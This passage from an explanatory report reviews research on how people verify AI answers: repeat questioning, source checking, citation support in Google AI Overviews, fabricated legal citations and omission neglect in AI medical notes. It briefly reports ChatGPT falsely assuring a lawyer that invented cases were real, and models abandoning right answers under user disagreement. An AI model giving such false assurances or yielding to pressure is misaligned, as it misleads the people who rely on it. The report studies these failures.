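This approach works less well for matters of judgement. Suppose a manager mentions that they like one of two job applicants, and the model recommends that applicant, citing their experience. The manager can confirm the experience, but that doesn't show whether the model would have made the same recommendation without knowing their preference, so here it does matter whether the explanation is faithful. To test this, the manager could ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the preference.

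None of the experiments above measured how a plain "why?" affects right and wrong answers. The closest was Tran's, in which the model was asked to answer again but not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 4% of its right answers and corrected none of its wrong ones. "Why?" might do better, because it leads to a longer reply and Lee's models corrected more errors when they could write more. But its main benefit probably comes from what the user does with the steps in the reply, and people who only read through an argument often miss its faults.

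### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A new conversation removes the pressure of the old one but gives the model no new information. In a fresh chat, Tran repeated the 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice, and the model corrected none of them. This result was very likely because the model always chose the most probable next word, so it would normally repeat itself. Commercial chatbots usually add some randomness, which makes a different answer more likely. Still, the same answer in two chats may only mean that the model reliably makes the same mistake.

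A user can also paste the answer into a new chat and ask for a review. Models sometimes miss an error in their own work but correct the same error when it appears to come from someone else, according to research cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). That paper reported that reviews in a fresh session were better at finding errors than those in the original session. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found scores of 28.6% and 27.1% on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

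Showing the model two competing answers side by side has better evidence behind it. The models Kim and Khashabi tested abandoned 31% of their right answers in this setup, compared with 45% when the same argument came from a user who disagreed. They also corrected fewer of their errors (56% against 66%), so part of the effect is that they changed their answers less often overall.

The person with flu could paste both totals, 2 grams and 4 grams, into a new chat without saying which one they believe. They would also need to include the ingredients from the sachet box, since the new chat would otherwise have no more information about the sachets than the old one.

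## Does checking facts and sources catch the errors?

People who compare an AI answer with a good source catch most of its errors. In an Australian experiment, participants who could read the original article caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers, while those who saw only an AI's explanation caught about 41%. In everyday use, though, few people open a source, and the pages an AI cites don't always support what it wrote.

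### Four steps, and how each can fail

To check a fact, a person has to pick out a claim, find evidence, judge whether the source is reliable and decide whether it supports the claim. The person with flu would need to decide to check "6 grams", find the leaflet, trust it over the chatbot and see that the limit it gives is below 6 grams. This is about as easy as a check can be, because the leaflet is in the packet and the claim is a single number.

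Even academic researchers, who work with sources every day, have trouble. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them think aloud as they used chatbots for their own research, and saw failures at every step.

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Picking out a claim | One researcher checked a quotation, found it was accurate and accepted the next two without checking |
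| Finding evidence | One asked for sources three times and received invented references and the same two links |
| Judging the source | One discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review |
| Deciding whether it supports the claim | Some searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased the passage |

Several researchers also received lists of papers that had relevant titles but didn't support the answer. Six researchers put off checking until they were ready to use the information in their own writing. That saves time, but someone who never uses the claim in their writing may remember it without having checked it. Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust language models, so ordinary users may well check less than they did. The study describes how checks failed but doesn't measure how many errors got through.

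### How often people open the sources

Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results, with links to the pages it draws on. In July 2025, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* described the browsing of 900 American adults who let an app record the pages they visited that March. They clicked a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't.

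Google objected that Pew's research used "a flawed methodology" and unrepresentative searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The method does have weaknesses, because Pew couldn't see people's screens and had to rerun their searches in April. It also recorded at most three links from each summary, so it would have missed clicks on any others, but those clicks would have to be very common to turn the 1% click rate into a high one.

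The comparison between 8% and 15% is less reliable, because searches that produce a summary are more often questions, and people may be less likely to click on a result after asking a question anyway. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomised field experiment, and found that Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

A newer paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), also puts clicks on the cited sources at about 1%. It uses a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, apparently the same data Pew used, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

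A click rate of 1% means that people hardly ever use a summary's own citations to check it. It doesn't mean that they wrongly trusted the other 99% of summaries, because many searches are too trivial to need a check, and some people may have checked the summary by clicking on an ordinary result.

People click on sources more often when they know they should be evaluating an answer, but the rates are still low. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12%. The students hovered over references more often, at a rate of about 22% for ChatGPT, but hovering can show the name of a source, not whether it supports the claim.

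### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Xu and colleagues measured how often a reader who opened an Overview's sources would find its claims there. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 Overviews. An AI model split these into 98,020 single claims and compared each one with the cited pages.

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
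| The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The claim isn't on the pages | 7.0% |
| The pages contradict the claim | 2.7% |
| The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. For example, one Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

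The 7.0% may be too high. The researchers couldn't read social media and video sites, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram made up about 13% of the citations. A claim that appeared only in a cited video would count as missing. A missing claim can also be true, since the model may have learned it elsewhere.

An average Overview contained about 13 claims, of which between one and two were unsupported. A reader who checked one claim at random would have a one in nine chance of finding an unsupported one, so it matters which claim they check.

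The results are much worse for health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google 3,611 of them in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

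The two studies aren't directly comparable. Only 74 of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were about health, and more than a third were about sport. The health questions were long and complicated, averaging 44 words. Agnoli and colleagues also judged whole statements instead of single facts, so one unsupported detail could count against an otherwise sound sentence. Their software agreed with human reviewers on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it disagreed, but the 56.7% includes a correction for this.

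About 18% of the Overviews for high-risk questions, such as those where a poor answer could delay emergency care, cited no sources, compared with about 6% for low-risk questions.

A page can also support a claim that is false. Agnoli and colleagues had an AI model grade the Overviews against criteria written by doctors, and Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. Support and accuracy were both measured automatically, and errors in those measurements could hide a weak link between the two. Even so, a reader who finds the claim on the cited page knows that the AI summarised the page faithfully, but still has to check whether the page is right.

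### Citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant

Some of the people CNTI interviewed treated a list of links as proof of accuracy. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this reaction in an experiment. On a website built for the study, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. About half of those who saw citations got relevant search results, and the rest got random links from other participants' questions.

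People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants checked the citations with their mouse for only about 10% of the answers that had any, although 42% of participants did so at least once. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they already have doubts. Some people may also have lost trust after seeing that a link was irrelevant to their question.

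The experiment measured trust but didn't record whether the answers were right. It shows that citations make people more inclined to believe an answer, but not how many more errors they accept as a result. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites another study in which sources made people more confident in the answers they gave with an AI's help.

### Lateral reading

To judge an unfamiliar website, professional fact-checkers leave it and open new tabs to find out who runs it and what independent sources say about it. This is called lateral reading. It suits people who don't know a subject well, because they can often judge a source's reputation more easily than its arguments.

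Lateral reading is harder with a chatbot. A web page usually has a publisher that a reader can look up, but a chatbot's answer may combine several pages with text that comes from none of them. When the chatbot supplies links, it also selects the evidence for its own answer. A reader who opens only those links may never see a page that contradicts the answer.

*When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) reports this difference in a study at the Technion, an Israeli university. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked 30 adults to advise a friend who was thinking of buying an expensive juice detox, and then to research a second topic of their choice. For each topic, participants used both Google and Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that cites sources and is now called Copilot.

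On Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources, and 23 visited official ones such as the Ministry of Health, even when these weren't the top results. With Bing Chat, half of the participants opened the cited pages, mainly to see whether the chatbot had summarised them correctly. This check, which the researchers call "representation evaluation", can catch a misquotation, but it won't show that the source is poor or that better sources disagree.

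Twelve participants judged Bing Chat by the kinds of sites it cited, such as news sites or academic journals, but nobody asked it why it had chosen those sites. The participants knew researchers were watching, so they probably checked more than they would have at home. The researchers didn't score whether people reached the right conclusions, so the study can't show how many errors each approach catches.

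Evidence on the quality of the sites AI systems cite is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the other results on the same page, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agnoli and colleagues found that the health pages cited in AI Overviews did worse than Google's top five results on four of six credibility criteria. The studies looked at different topics and measured credibility differently. Xu and colleagues used ratings of news sites, which covered only 60% of the citations, while Agnoli and colleagues checked for features such as a named author and a date.

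The credibility of the cited sources also depends on the chatbot. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants on topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o more often cited unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

A link to a reputable source is also weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims.

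### When searching backfires

People can run their own search instead of relying on the chatbot's links, but this can also mislead them. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles.

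In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false article than people who were not. In the fifth, which required a search, the difference was 10.7 points. In the second experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

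The researchers suggest that searchers fell into "data voids", where few reliable pages exist on a topic and unreliable ones fill the results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, but no search for "famine" without "engineered" did.

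Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. In those two experiments, searching seems mostly to have made people more willing to believe any article, true or false. In the other three, belief in false articles rose by about 7 points and belief in true ones by only 2 to 5, so people seem to have become worse at telling them apart.

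Misleading news articles are often repeated on several sites, but an error a model has just made up may appear nowhere else. If a model got the maximum dose of paracetamol wrong, a search would probably bring up the correct limit straight away. The danger is greater when the model's mistake is already common online, as in *The Decision to Verify*, where ordinary web searching didn't predict whether people answered correctly. Searching with neutral terms may be safer than using the chatbot's own sentence, though Aslett and colleagues didn't test this by assigning people different terms.

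### The article, a few passages or an explanation

In a study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge AI answers when they have something to check them against. Each of the 162 participants, all in the United States, judged 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found.

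The AI's original answers were all accurate, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong ones. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. For example, an article on the capercaillie, a large woodland bird, described a study in Scotland, but the wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada. Other errors were harder to spot, such as false figures for how many more chicks survived.

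Each participant had one of three aids:

- The full article, which they could search.
- The three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, which a search program had retrieved.
- An explanation of the answer by an AI model.

Irons and colleagues report how accurate people's judgements were and how often they accepted the AI's answers. These two averages are enough to estimate the error detection rate (h) and the false alarm rate (f). With 30% of the answers wrong:

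Accuracy = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3h

Acceptance = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − h)

Subtracting one from the other removes f and leaves:

h = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

People who had the full article judged 85.7% of the AI's answers correctly and accepted 71.5% of them. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures imply that people rejected about 74% of the wrong answers and about 9% of the correct ones.

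| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| False alarm rate | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

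The last four rows are calculated from group means and don't appear in the study. The calculation treats each group as one person, and the explanation group's sensitivity (d′) is especially uncertain because its false alarm rate is close to zero. If that rate were 3% instead of 2%, d′ would be about 1.6. The explanation group's low detection rate is more certain, because Irons and colleagues tested accuracy on the wrong answers separately and found that it did significantly worse than the other two groups.

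The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers and hardly changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With that same ability, they would have caught about 71% of the errors if they had been as strict as the people who had the full article.

Overall accuracy shows little of this because most of the answers were right, and the three groups' scores didn't differ significantly. The groups were also about equally confident in their judgements, so people who missed most of the errors didn't realise they were doing badly.

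Participants who were given explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the full article or the passages. But they rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passages group.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with an explanation. People with passages accepted fewer lists and summaries than people with the article, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them.

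Participants in the explanation group read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, right or wrong. Even so, it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. These participants couldn't see the article, so such explanations probably helped them find many of the errors they caught. A tool that tried to find mistakes might have helped them more.

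The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the subject, and the analysis excluded articles for which they barely used their aid. The detection rates therefore describe people who, unlike most users of AI summaries, check what they read.

### AI help for human fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar pattern in a task closer to everyday fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked paid online workers to judge whether sentences from Google's AI model Gemini were accurate. The workers could search the web, and some also had an AI assistant that searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

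The assistant's verdicts were right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But people did better than the assistant on 280 sentences where it had little confidence in its verdict. The researchers therefore looked at which parts of its output would help people with these hard cases.

Only the version that showed the search results and quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict clearly raised accuracy, from about 69% to 73%. When the hidden verdict was right, people with this version judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

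People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better when the assistant was right, and were about 86% accurate. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people, even though it warned them that its evidence could mislead and its verdict could be wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

The advantage of showing only evidence didn't last. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, most likely because the workers had more practice, although weaker workers may also have dropped out. The quotations no longer made a clear difference on the hard sentences, and showing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

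Judgements were most accurate when the assistant judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people with quotations decided the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, more often than either people or the assistant alone. An ordinary user can't easily copy it, because it requires a reliable measure of the AI's confidence and several people checking the same sentence.

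Many users ask another chatbot whether a claim is true. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated. The models had to choose PolitiFact's exact rating from six options, and did poorly even with web search. When the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

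That improvement is a poor measure of how well models weigh evidence, because the summaries came from the same articles that supplied the correct ratings. It does show that the models' accuracy depends heavily on finding the right page. Newer models may be better at searching.

### Professionals who didn't check

Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to catch, since a person only has to look up whether the work exists, but some professionals don't. In a small survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 journal or conference reviewers, 77% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

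The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury from a metal serving cart. In 2023, his lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions that didn't exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes and told him he could find it in legal databases. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000.

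Schwartz checked the right claim but relied on the chatbot for the evidence. A search in one of those databases would have exposed the problem in minutes. Irons and colleagues note that such cases have led to policies that make users of AI tools responsible for the accuracy of the tools' answers.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI had invented. It listed more than 500 cases by late 2025 and was growing daily, so the total a year later is probably much higher. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so not all of the failures were by professionals. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed, so the number that judges and opposing lawyers missed is unknown.

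## Why is missing context hard to notice?

Missing context is harder to notice than a false claim because there is no statement for the reader to doubt. To find an omission, a reader must already have some idea of what a complete answer contains. In the flu example, someone who reads "6 grams" might open the leaflet to check it, but nothing in the reply would make them think of lemon sachets.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people overlook missing information, even when the gaps are large. There is much less evidence that people miss omissions more often than they miss false statements, and in one small experiment doctors caught about as many of each. AI models that review medical notes, however, are good at spotting false additions but little better than chance at spotting omissions, unless they first list what the note should contain.

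### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one that showed why a car might not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged under each branch.

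Some participants saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. They should have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems", but they counted only a small part of them there.

| Branches removed | "All other problems" should have received | Participants gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

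The middle column adds up what people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and to "all other problems".

A flat battery is probably the best-known reason a car won't start. Most participants who saw the tree without a battery branch must have known about flat batteries, but looking at the tree didn't remind them of this cause. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated what was missing. When the researchers asked participants to think about how complete the tree was, their estimates for "all other problems" rose but were still too low.

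*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment supported the first explanation most broadly, and the second added to the problem in some cases. If the same is true of AI answers, distrusting the model won't be enough to reveal a gap, because the user still has to think of what is missing.

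### Gaps in rules and product descriptions

In 1977, the psychologist Ellen Markman explained a card game to children in the first three years of primary school. She told them that the player with the "special card" would win the cards, but didn't say what made a card special. Many of the youngest children said they understood and realised something was missing only when they tried to play. Markman concluded that they had listened to the instructions without working through them in their heads.

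Adults would probably notice such an obvious gap, but they can use the same remedy for less obvious ones. Someone who imagines following a recipe step by step will notice that it gives no oven temperature. This works less well when the missing item isn't a step. The person with flu could imagine taking two tablets every few hours and find no problem, because the lemon sachets aren't part of that routine.

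The term "omission neglect" comes from consumer research. David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues gave people short product descriptions that lacked important details. People who knew little about the type of product tended to form strong opinions anyway, while more knowledgeable people were more likely to notice the gaps and judge cautiously. People also tended to rate whichever features the description included as more important than those it left out.

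An AI answer could have a similar effect. If it compares two laptops on price, speed and screen size, a reader may assume these are the things that matter and forget about battery life. Anthropic found that users identified missing context 5.2 percentage points less often when Claude had made an artifact. This is consistent with such an effect, although there are other explanations.

### Half the information feels like enough

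In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay separate and hope for rain. Some participants read three arguments for each option and one neutral point. The others read the same article without the arguments for one of the options.

| Arguments in the article | Recommended merging |
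|---|---|
| Both sides | 55% |
| Only for merging | about 88% |
| Only for staying separate | about 23% |

People who read only one side rated their information just as adequate as people who read both did. They felt just as competent to decide, and they were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65). Apparently, they weren't suspicious of an article that listed only the benefits of one option.

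The adequacy scale imperfectly measures whether people noticed a gap, because it combined the quantity of information with its relevance, importance and trustworthiness. Participants also answered a separate question about whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, and their average answers were also similar across the groups. The decision was hypothetical, and participants had no particular reason to think the researchers had held anything back.

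Half of the people who had read one side then read the missing arguments. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that the groups' overall support for merging became similar to that of people who had read both sides from the start. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67. So people were willing to use the missing information when someone gave it to them, but hadn't noticed before that it was missing.

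### Accurate summaries that mislead

A text can leave readers with a false belief even if every sentence in it is true. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* gives the example of a compound in broccoli that slowed cancer growth in mice. Without the words "in mice", the finding sounds much more relevant to human health.

The example comes from an experiment in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026). In the experiment, 149 hired freelance writers, not AI models, wrote 595 short summaries of research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Each writer could earn a bonus for one of three things: informing readers, getting them to click for more, or writing something that readers thought others would share.

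| Writer's goal | Summaries that mentioned who or what was studied | Readers who clicked for more |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 48% | 20% |
| Get clicks | 39% | 25% |
| Get shares | 34% | 24% |

The click rates are averages over all the summaries that readers saw, so 25% means one click for every four summaries.

Writers who wanted attention didn't make more factual errors. Summaries contained fewer than 0.4 inaccurate statements on average, whatever the writer's goal. But the writers who wanted attention included fewer details of the research. Experiments with more than 3,700 readers measured the effects. With the summary in front of them, readers correctly answered 51% of questions about the study's sample if the writer's goal was to inform, and 38% if it was to get clicks or shares. Among those who got such a question wrong, readers of the attention-seeking summaries were more likely to think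 the participants were typical of Americans. Readers of the summaries written for clicks were also more likely to believe that doctors officially recommended the behaviour in question, though in four of the five cases they didn't.

Readers who clicked on a summary got the full version, a page or two about the research, and learned more. But readers didn't open the full version for at least three-quarters of the summaries. People have less reason to open it if they don't realise that the summary leaves something out. Some readers may also not have been interested, since they had no financial incentive to click.

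In a side experiment, Serra-Garcia had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write 360 summaries with the same goals. The model also left out details when the goal was to attract attention, but the effect was smaller because it stayed closer to its source material. Newer models may behave differently. Still, someone who asks a chatbot for a short, catchy summary could get one that passes a fact-check but gives the wrong impression.

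### Omissions in AI-written medical text

Most of the evidence on what AI leaves out comes from medicine, where models now draft notes, summaries and replies to patients. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In another review, of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits of notes by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note.

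Medical advice can have the same problem. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who studies text generation, describes a test of AI recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of cases, the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of these were omissions. Yet when Reiter searched the papers from a leading 2025 conference on language technology, he found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission".

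These figures depend on what the reviewers think the text should contain. Every summary leaves things out, and people can disagree about which details matter. AI models can too. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was higher, at 0.66, in a test with written grading rules, but that test used a different pair of models and different details.

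Fixing an omission can also take longer than deleting a false sentence, because someone has to find and add the missing information. Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI drafts with replies written by healthcare professionals. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context. The researchers conclude that doctors may spend more time editing such drafts than writing a reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

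### Do doctors catch what is missing?

The most direct test of whether omissions are harder to notice than false statements found no difference. Fox and colleagues describe the experiment, in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review them. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

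This doesn't show that omissions are as easy for everyone to notice as false claims. Doctors regularly answer patients' messages, so they have an idea of what a good reply contains, which most chatbot users lack. The experiment also had only 20 doctors, too few to rule out a moderate difference. They missed most errors of both kinds, perhaps because they read the drafts quickly, and quick readers can miss even obvious false claims.

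Doctors find more omissions when they have the original record beside them and are looking for gaps. In Bedi and colleagues' *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read medical documents alongside AI summaries and highlighted important sentences the summaries had left out. Fox and colleagues put the share of omissions clinicians found this way at 50.4%, a figure they consider optimistic. A source document helps because the reader can go through it line by line, but a chatbot user often has nothing to compare the answer with.

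For some documents, the clinicians also saw automatic flags marking possible omissions. The flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves, for a total of 79%. This total overstates the benefit to patients, because it counts a flagged omission as found even if the clinician ignored the flag. Only 17.7% of the flags pointed to something on the researchers' list of true omissions, but the clinicians' own highlights were no more precise by that standard. Part of the reason may be that the clinicians and researchers disagreed about what was important.

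Some omissions are easier to catch because they disrupt the surrounding text. A missing word may make a sentence read oddly or contradict the next one, while a note that never mentions an allergy still reads normally. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught 62% of them on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

### AI judges and missing facts

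Companies that make AI scribes often use a second model, called an AI judge, to check the notes. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI output, tested whether such judges notice omissions. They built 500 pairs of medical notes from acted or invented consultations. In each pair, one note was sound and the other had a single error, either a missing fact or something the researchers had added or altered. The judge could also read the transcript of the consultation.

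The first measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than its sound counterpart, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, this measure ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

The instructions for one judge already in commercial use included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line and a related mention didn't help. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the judge's score slightly, from 0.51 to 0.56. Having it vote several times or rewording the prompt also did little.

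The successful approach turned one open question ("Is anything missing?") into many closed ones. The model first listed the facts that the consultation had established, then checked whether each one was in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this with separate steps for listing and checking, and with a single prompt that asked for both. The table shows how often each method flagged a note without a sound version of the same note to compare it with.

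| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged sound notes | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the note for accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% | about 0.1 |
| Give a yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% | about 0.3 |
| List the facts, then check each one (separate steps) | 24.6% | 2.7% | about 1.2 |
| List the facts, then check each one (single prompt) | 36.9% | 6.2% | about 1.2 |

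The d′ values are calculated from the two rates and don't appear in the paper. The yes/no judge caught the most omissions, but only because it flagged so many notes, including nearly a third of the sound ones. Like Ben in the earlier example, it flagged problems readily but was not good at telling real problems from false ones. The two methods that began with a list were much better at this, though they still missed most of the omissions.

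When the judge model gave one overall score, it ranked 57% of the pairs correctly without a list of facts and 63% with a ready-made list. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, it ranked 79% correctly. The researchers estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

The version with separate steps became worse at detecting false additions. It ranked only 66% of those pairs correctly, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge, because a list of required facts doesn't help identify extra ones. Both versions also did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt flagged 7% of such notes, and the version with separate steps flagged none in a smaller test.

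One objection is that the researchers created the omissions by listing facts and removing one, which gives an advantage to judges that list facts. They reply that a separately written list-based method, which shared no prompts with theirs, ranked pairs about as well as theirs did. A doctor who didn't know which method had made which judgment also agreed with theirs on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, though this doctor was one of the paper's authors.

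### Context the user never supplied

An answer sometimes lacks context because the question left it out. *Using large language model to guide patients to create efficient and comprehensive clinical care message* (2024) gives the example of patients who write to ask for an antiviral drug for COVID-19 but don't say when their symptoms began. The doctor needs that date to decide whether they qualify and has to write back to ask for it. A chatbot may answer without asking.

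Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied how people consult chatbots about symptoms in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their choice. Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, then said what the condition might be and what the patient should do.

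The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. Participants who used the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than participants who used other sources.

Missing context explains part of the difference. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message contained only some of the relevant information. But the models still named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, about twice as often as participants did in their final answers. So much of the difference arose after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, for example because participants didn't pick it out from the other suggestions.

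The participants described someone else's symptoms from a written scenario, and people may describe their own differently. People know more about their own bodies but may not know which details a doctor would want, and being ill or worried could make them forget some. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions before answering.

Users can ask the model, "What else do you need to know about me before you answer?", but this depends on the model asking the right questions. The person with flu may not think of a lemon drink as medicine, so the model would have to ask "Are you taking anything else, including hot drinks for colds?" and not just "Do you take any other medicines?"

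### Writing down the requirements first

Readers can look for omissions by deciding what a good answer must contain before they read it. For example, the person with flu could write six questions about paracetamol, then check which ones the flawed reply from the beginning of this report answers.

| Question written beforehand | What the reply says |
|---|---|
| How much can I take at once? | Nothing |
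| How long should I wait between doses? | "Whenever the fever comes back" |
| What is the most I can take in 24 hours? | 6 grams |
| Does it matter what else I'm taking? | Nothing |
| Who should take less, or none? | Only that the limit is for "a healthy adult" |
| What should I do if I take too much? | Nothing |

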